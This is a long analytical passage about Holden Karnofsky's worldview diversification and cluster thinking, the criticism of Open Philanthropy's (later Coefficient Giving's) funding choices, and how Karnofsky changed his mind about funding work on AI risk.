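His first reply was that giving has diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a fixed sum does 1 unit of good in each of nine of them and 5 units in the best. Giving one such sum to each worldview does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten sums to the best does 2 × 5 = 10. If the best worldview is k times as good as the others, spreading the money does k + 9 units and concentrating it does 2k, so concentrating does more good only when k is above 9.

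| How many times as good the best worldview is | Spreading evenly | Concentrating on the best |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 10 |
| 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 109 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10,009 | 20,000 |

A funder can also split the money unevenly. If returns diminish at the same rate at every scale, the best split in the first row gives about 53% to the best worldview and produces about 15.7 units of good. In the last row, the best split gives the other nine worldviews less than 0.01% of the money in total.

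Karnofsky acknowledged that the expected-value argument thus works only if the worldviews are fairly close in value. He thought they were "in the same ballpark" once he allowed for the chance that his whole way of modelling expected value was wrong. He found this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally and described it as probably "something along the lines of cluster thinking". A person who accepts the figure of 10,000 and multiplies it by even a 1% chance that hens count equally still gets 100, far above 9. To bring the causes closer together, Karnofsky had to limit how much that calculation could count, as cluster thinking does.

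In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky added errors to the example with ten worldviews. One of them, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000, and another is worth nothing. Spreading resources across all ten does at least 1,008 units of good, while concentrating on the apparent best does about 208 in expectation. Spreading has a much larger apparent advantage here, but it relies on the same assumption. A one-in-ten chance of being worth 1,000 raises the expected value of the apparent best worldview to 104 and that of each of the others to 100.8, so the errors make all ten nearly equal.

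### Arguments that don't need similar values

Karnofsky also imagined people with different values making an agreement before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up much richer than the rest will put some money into everyone's favourite causes. Under his assumption about diminishing returns, the rich person loses at most half of what they could have achieved by their own values, while the others gain a great deal. This "veil of ignorance" argument avoids the need for a common unit for hens and people, but it treats one funder's doubts as though they were several people with a claim on the money.

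The argument from option value doesn't require the worldviews to be close either. If Open Philanthropy changes its mind in ten years, it will benefit from having staff who already know the newly favoured field. Working in many causes also makes it useful to more donors, keeps the work interesting for staff and raises the chance that some high-risk project will visibly succeed. These are good reasons to do some work in several fields, though that might cost much less than running a full programme in each. Karnofsky didn't think the policy made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

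In 2018, Karnofsky described how Open Philanthropy might divide its capital into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants. The main worldviews were a long-termist one, concerned with the distant future, and two near-termist ones, only one of which counted animals. He had also considered treating the choice between sequence and cluster thinking as a division between worldviews, but didn't include it among the main ones.

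Karnofsky had come to doubt that a single unit could measure the good done for both humans and chickens. A donor might think it equally likely that a human is worth 100 chickens or a billion chickens (the second figure is invented). Measured in human lives, a chicken is then worth either one hundredth or one billionth, which averages about one two-hundredth, so 200 chickens equal a human. Measured in chickens, the average value of a human is about 500 million. On the 2016 estimates, the first method makes hen campaigns 50 times as good as bednets, while the second makes bednets 50,000 times as good as hen campaigns. He found measuring in human lives more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing between the two.

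Money could move between the buckets. Long-termists and near-termists might agree that the long-termist bucket gets more if the risk of civilization collapsing within a century turns out to be high, and less if it's low. Open Philanthropy could also enforce an agreement that the two sides would have made before anyone studied the risks.

A further principle would favor exceptional opportunities. Karnofsky imagined a funder who values a year of a chicken's life at 0.5% of a year of a human's. By funding campaigns for chickens, it can improve 1,000 chicken years per dollar, worth 5 human years. The funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million, or 2 per dollar. The treatment would do less than half as much good per dollar as the chicken campaigns but about 1,000 times as much as the usual ways of helping people, and Karnofsky thought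 there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

Karnofsky expected long-termist buckets to get at least half of the money, and about 10% to go to what he called straightforward charity, which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. He wanted to spend at least $50 million a year on policy and the same on scientific research, partly to build expertise. These figures were judgments about how much each worldview deserved, not the output of a formula, and Good Ventures had the final say.

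### What critics made of it

Eight months before Karnofsky's 2016 post, Michael Dickens argued in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* that a large funder should concentrate on one or a few causes. He compared the hen campaigns with a criminal justice grant that Open Philanthropy thought would prevent a year of imprisonment for every $29. The campaigns prevented 38 to 250 years in a cage per dollar, so the grants are equally good only if a year in prison is about 1,100 to 7,200 times as bad as a year in a cage. Dickens thought the hen campaigns were about 1,000 times as good, and that the field could absorb $100 million a year before its returns fell enough to make criminal justice competitive.

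Dickens also anticipated the reply that a cluster thinker might discount the hen estimate for lack of robustness. He considered the criminal justice estimate at least as shaky, so the discounts should roughly cancel out. This is a strong objection to discounting only the larger estimate, but a weaker one to arguments from the veil of ignorance or option value. A commenter suggested several reasons like these, including that a foundation known for how it chooses causes, rather than for one cause, can do more to persuade other donors to choose carefully.

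Other critics accepted the policy but doubted that Open Philanthropy had identified the right worldviews. Michael Plant, in the Happier Lives Institute's *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework* (2022), took a worldview to be a set of philosophical assumptions. He discussed three theories of wellbeing, three views of how bad death is and two views of how to value future people, which combine in 18 ways. He thought a funder committed to backing every plausible worldview should back more than one of these within global health. He suggested four, some of which would judge programmes by people's own reports of how happy or satisfied they are, whereas Open Philanthropy's framework compared health and income. Using such reports, his institute had found therapy for depression in poor countries to be about nine times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

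Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, replied that worldviews were never meant to be philosophical positions. He said they mix beliefs about facts, values and methods, and that adding one needs a strong reason because each new one makes grants harder to compare and creates practical difficulties. Berger conceded that Open Philanthropy hadn't explained the concept well and that the case for diversification "remains undertheorized". He was less worried about consistency than a philosopher would be and wanted to know how a criticism would change the grants. He thought Plant's points overall would mostly favour more of the existing work on saving children's lives and fighting factory farming. Plant answered that the choice between two of the views of death could by itself change the value of saving lives relative to improving them by a factor of five or more. The exchange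 left unclear who decides which assumptions are worth a separate budget, and on what grounds.

In *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* (2024), Richard Chappell argued that there is no good philosophical basis for a bucket that considers only humans who are alive now or soon will be. He proposed three new buckets: reducing suffering in any species, reliably increasing what humanity is able to do, and taking long shots with very high stakes. Global health would belong in the second, because healthy people go on to help others in ways that nobody can trace in detail. The division between reliable work and long shots depends largely on how far a donor trusts explicit expected-value estimates, which is the question Karnofsky had raised in 2014. Chappell also wanted to give common sense extra weight in case good principles that nobody has yet identified support it. This closely resembles cluster thinking,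 though he didn't cite Karnofsky's essay.

Rohin Shah replied in the comments that Chappell's scheme would change global health far more than he admitted. A funder aiming to increase human capacity might avoid people in extreme poverty, spend more on education, and either care less about infant deaths or start paying for higher birth rates. Chappell thought helping poor people would still be the better choice because it is so much cheaper, and that saving infants is a cheap way to add capacity. He also pointed out that GiveWell had looked for good education programmes early on but gave up when it found none. Shah's objection still has force, because most people who give to global health want to save the child regardless of what the child later contributes.

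In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Nuño Sempere showed that fixed yearly budgets are inconsistent over time and waste opportunities. In an example with invented figures, moving $1 million from hens to bednets this year would gain 12,000 human years and lose 80 million hen years. Next year, when better hen campaigns are available, moving $1 million back would lose 8,000 human years and gain 120 million hen years. A funder that makes both transfers ends up with 4,000 more human years and 40 million more hen years for the same money. Keeping the budgets fixed is therefore worse for both worldviews, however much a hen year is worth relative to a human year.

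Sempere wanted funders to estimate the relative value of different causes and divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each was equally valuable. He admitted that nobody could yet do this, since estimates for work on the distant future were very rudimentary. A commenter on *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* replied that fixed yearly budgets cause the same waste under a single worldview, and that a worldview could avoid it by borrowing from its own future budget. The commenter also favoured trades between worldviews but warned that a worldview under which spending seemed more urgent every year could borrow from the others forever. Buckets protect each worldview in case another is badly wrong, so they are a kind of sandboxing. Sempere's example is a sound objection to rigid budgets, but Karnofsky's 2018 plan already allowed for trades. The two disagree more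 deeply about whether exchange rates between causes can mean anything when the causes rest on different values.

### Coefficient Giving's choices in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving still uses the concept. Its late-2025 explainer, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an "animal-inclusive" one. The main argument for diversifying has changed since 2016, when Karnofsky began with expected value and then raised the possibility that some values have no common scale. Coefficient Giving now considers the lack of a common scale the most compelling reason to diversify, and diminishing returns a secondary one. It divides money among worldviews based on how credible it finds each one overall, and accepts that this won't maximize impact by any single standard. The explainer draws on the 2016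 post but doesn't mention cluster thinking.

Within a portfolio, the method is closer to ordinary expected value. Oehlsen (2024) described in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used a general measure of impact per dollar to choose among causes in global health and wellbeing. It will therefore compare a malaria grant and a grant to raise incomes on one scale, but it relies on judgment to divide money between worldviews.

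That judgment now covers much larger sums. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before. Over $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures, who can support a single fund or ask for advice on dividing their money. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. It later raised this to $1 billion, about as much as it had given to all causes in 2025. GiveWell reported in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it made $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million by the middle of 2026.

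Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge. It expected other donors to give much more to such work in future, and wanted to fill gaps now while helping charities grow enough to use that money. This reasoning is about timing and doesn't imply that the global health worldview had become more credible. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also announced that it was urgently expanding its work on AI and biosecurity. The explainer gives no percentages for the four worldviews and disclaims any precise formula. A commenter on the forum thread *Eric Dalva's quick takes* says Coefficient Giving now lists only selected grants on its funds' pages, which would make it hard for an outsider to work out the percentages.

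## What the idea meant for funding work on AI risk

In 2012, Karnofsky publicly argued against giving to a charity that worked on risks from AI. By 2016, he had made those risks a priority for Open Philanthropy. "Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking" came out halfway between, in 2014. By his own account, he was slow to change his mind because he trusted what he took to be expert opinion over an argument whose basic logic he accepted. The way he eventually changed it mostly fits the essay's advice, but he didn't credit the essay, and the experience made him trust that kind of outside view less.

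### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007, when people who would later be part of the effective altruism community introduced him to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. Both were worried about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of making sure that a very powerful AI system has goals in line with human values. Karnofsky accepted that such systems were possible and that nothing guaranteed they would be friendly. But he felt unqualified to judge the Institute's ideas, and few people with relevant expertise endorsed them. He concluded that strong counterarguments probably existed even though he didn't know what they were, an early example of what he later called cluster thinking.

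In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI brought enormous risks and benefits that deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. The next year he looked for the counterargument he had lacked to the Institute's case, and thought he had found it in the difference between tools and agents. A tool works out an answer and leaves the action to a person, as a map app does when it suggests a route, while an agent acts on its own to reach a goal. The Institute seemed to assume that powerful AI systems would be agents, but none of its supporters could explain to his satisfaction why that was likely. His friends in technical fields often found the idea of tools intuitive.

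In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized the Institute's claims as wrong and poorly argued, and said its work might even make an AI catastrophe more likely. He also pointed to its lack of impressive achievements or endorsements, and thought its staff resisted putting their views to any measurable test. Some supporters had told him the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made the Institute the best charity. He rejected this argument, and noted that the Institute's own representatives did too.

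Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft and largely agreed. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". He put the complaint about tools in the second group. Karnofsky counted this candour in the Institute's favour. A cluster thinker would also see the admission that some answers were unwritten as a large concession, because an argument deserves limited weight until it is written out clearly enough for outsiders to test.

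### Likely dangers and unlikely rescues

Karnofsky's technical supplement to the 2014 essay lists misconceptions about him, including the belief that his method ruled out any charity trying to prevent human extinction. He replied that he had long considered global catastrophic risks a promising cause, and that his rule of thumb about taking precautions supported work on them even without precise estimates of expected value. He wrote that a donor could even back a charity with a very small chance of success after getting to know the people and the issues well enough to reduce the uncertainty. The essay itself lists longtermists' views on such risks among the ideas he once underrated.

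MIRI reviewed the supplement and asked Karnofsky to add that MIRI believed it was working on a high-probability risk. The probability matters because the standard objection to such charities, the one behind Pascal's mugging, is that the case for funding them multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives. Suppose instead that a donor believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and that a $10 million project would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. The project would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $125 each, without counting future generations.

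The correction doesn't settle the question, though. In this example (the figures are invented), the danger is likely, but the project has only a one in 100,000 chance of preventing it. If the donor has overestimated the project's effect by a factor of 100, saving a life costs $12,500. And Karnofsky's limit applies to uncertain arguments, whether or not their probabilities are small, because a guess of 10% can be as unreliable as a guess of one in a billion.

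Karnofsky came to agree with MIRI on the narrower point. In a January 2014 conversation about existential risk with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks and thought them a better focus than existential risks alone. He later said a conversation that month had helped show him that leading staff at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute hardly used Pascal's mugging arguments. They expected to give positive reasons for assigning the key scenarios a probability of 1% or 10% or more. For some years he had thought Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters, although the term came from MIRI, which had always opposed such reasoning.

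### What changed his mind

Karnofsky explained the change in September 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. His reasons concerned what experts thought, the arguments themselves, and how far he trusted the people making those arguments.

Karnofsky gave most weight to the experts. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic this important would have a community of qualified people who knew it well and had good reasons for ignoring MIRI. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. GiveWell's staff began a brief investigation in January 2014. The resulting write-up, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called it plausible that AI would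 be able to do many or even all human cognitive tasks within the century. By June 2014, the month he published the essay, Karnofsky's best guess was that researchers were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on.

The reception of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was very close to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that value alignment was a real problem. The critics' objections seemed weak to Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher make his own point about tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments he had imagined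 for years didn't exist.

This is an odd kind of expert evidence, because most experts hadn't endorsed the argument, and Karnofsky didn't read the open letter that followed the conference as an endorsement of Bostrom's book. But he had learned that the experts' silence meant very little. His 2014 warning to amateur stock traders applied only to markets that many clever people study. He had assumed that AI risk was just as heavily studied, then discovered that it was neglected. He concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

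The arguments themselves changed less. Karnofsky learned more about reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and saw that it might make agents easier and faster to build than tools. He had also guessed that people would generally be able to see how an AI system reached its answers, but deep learning made that look extremely hard. Both points weakened his main objection from 2012, though he still thought the tool approach had some potential. During 2015 he also significantly changed his view of how soon transformative AI might arrive.

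His growing trust in effective altruists is the weakest of the three. He thought that people such as Carl Shulman had investigated these questions critically, and that MIRI had become better run. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy, but he considered his changing social circle a minor factor. The larger problem is double-counting, because the success of the AI argument was one of his main reasons for trusting the community, and that trust made him more inclined to accept the argument. Karnofsky acknowledged that his changes of mind had partly driven one another. The formula in his supplement would overstate how much such reasons add, as it would for any overlapping models.

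### Whether cluster thinking helped

Much of what Karnofsky did between 2013 and 2015 fits the essay's advice to make an argument more robust instead of just defending its logic. He asked researchers for their objections, watched how critics responded to a careful version of the argument about AI risk, sent staff to a conference and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. But he might have done all this without any theory of cluster thinking, as any careful funder would.

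Karnofsky linked the essay to AI only in his 2016 account. There he cited it and two GiveWell posts from 2011 as pieces he wrote with effective altruists in mind, because he thought they accepted extraordinary claims without extraordinary evidence. This ties the essay to his earlier scepticism about AI risk. It's plausible that the essay also shaped his later change of mind, but he didn't say so.

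Karnofsky drew lessons from the delay that loosened the essay's advice. He would be less ready to treat a lack of expert endorsements as a sign that an argument was wrong. He would spend more time investigating strange ideas, and would need less proof that people had failed to engage with them. He now thought that simple, logical arguments with surprising implications usually deserved serious attention until somebody found a flaw, whereas in 2014 he had defended giving such arguments little weight even when he could find no flaw himself. He still thought it unwise to act on an idea just because it was logical, and wanted thorough investigation first.

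Karnofsky used to think he should become more like people with impressive achievements. This implied that learning more about these topics would bring him closer to conventional wisdom, but it took him further away. The essay similarly predicts that correcting mistakes in a long chain of reasoning will usually bring its conclusion back towards what is normal. This was the most consequential case he had, although one case can't refute a claim about what usually happens.

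Karnofsky also cited history. He was surprised by how many of philanthropy's successes came close to their founders' original plans, and by how well the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's views had aged, although Bentham reached them by simple logic that many people found repugnant. Famous thinkers are a biased sample, since people remember those who were right. Karnofsky tried to correct for this by checking what prominent scientists had believed outside their own fields, and found fewer bad mistakes than he had expected.

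It is unclear whether the delay was a mistake. Karnofsky didn't think he had missed an obvious fallacy, and said he had needed new evidence to change his mind. But if Bostrom's message was much the same as MIRI's, he had mainly been waiting for other people's reaction to it. The wait probably did little harm at first, because GiveWell didn't start looking at causes like this until 2011.

### From a changed view to grants

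By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real but wasn't sure that work on it needed his money. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the field, and the events that had persuaded Karnofsky might have persuaded other donors too. Open Philanthropy helped fund the research competition that Musk's gift paid for, and over the following year Karnofsky decided that there was still plenty to do.

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, May 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky then made the case for funding in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, where he rated the cause as extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. He said Open Philanthropy would place a larger "bet" on it that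 year than on its other focus areas, though not necessarily in money. These ratings don't reveal whether he was using sequence or cluster thinking, because scoring a cause on several criteria resembles cluster thinking, but effective altruists often multiply these three to estimate expected value.

By October 2016, Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of that, $5.5 million went to launch a research centre led by Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy kept funding its other causes, as its policy of worldview diversification required. Karnofsky later left the organisation and joined the AI company Anthropic in early 2025.

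### Events without a precedent

Some of Karnofsky's early contacts thought his appeal to outside views was really an "absurdity heuristic", an emotional resistance to anything that sounds wacky. He said he had watched for this in himself and couldn't rule it out. A broader worry is that track records and conventional opinion are least useful for judging events that have never happened. Robert Wiblin raised a similar objection, that cluster thinking fails when the most is at stake. Karnofsky had conceded part of this worry in the essay on GiveWell's blog, where he credited sequence thinking with good predictions "in radically unfamiliar contexts".

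Even an unprecedented event can be compared with earlier ones, however. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI compares it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and he defended long-range forecasting partly by noting that past futurists had been right more often than he expected. Those revolutions make it easier to believe that a technology could transform the world, but they help much less in judging whether people would lose control of it, since neither produced machines with goals of their own.

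People who work on AI policy still use the essay's terms to explain their disagreements. Trevor Levin, who posts as tlevin and works on AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, described a disagreement with people he had met at an effective altruism conference. They often asked whether a policy or technical win would matter unless some harder step also succeeded. Levin thought the harder step might well fail but the first win could still matter a great deal, and he could describe how. He called this a difference between sequence and cluster thinking.

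A commenter objected that a sequence thinker can add Levin's scenario to the model. Suppose a law is worth 100 if a harder international agreement follows, and the chance of that is 10%. A model that ignores every other outcome values the law at 10. If there is also a 30% chance that the law is worth 50 when the agreement fails, adding that outcome to the same model raises the law's value to 23.5. The reply was that sequence thinking can do this but tends to produce models with too few causal links, which make some steps look essential when they aren't.

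The commenter replied that the terms were no longer being used as Karnofsky had defined them. Karnofsky had contrasted using one model with weighing the conclusions of several, and leaving out a known mechanism is a different mistake. The commenter also doubted that sequence thinkers had a record of making that mistake. The commenter was right about the definitions, and nobody showed that such a record existed. The practical warning is still useful, and it adds to the essay. Karnofsky had mainly worried that missing factors make ambitious plans look too good, but in Levin's example a missing factor makes a modest plan look worthless.

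In *Levin's quick takes*, Levin also recommends tracking and weighing many arguments by listing them in a spreadsheet with a score for each. When someone gave him an opinion, he could check whether the argument was already there. If it was, he sometimes raised its score from, say, 4 to 5 because the person was persuasive, and sometimes changed nothing. He thought this worked better than reducing a decision to a single decisive argument. The spreadsheet also makes it harder to count the same argument twice when several people repeat it, an easy mistake in a community where most people have read the same books.
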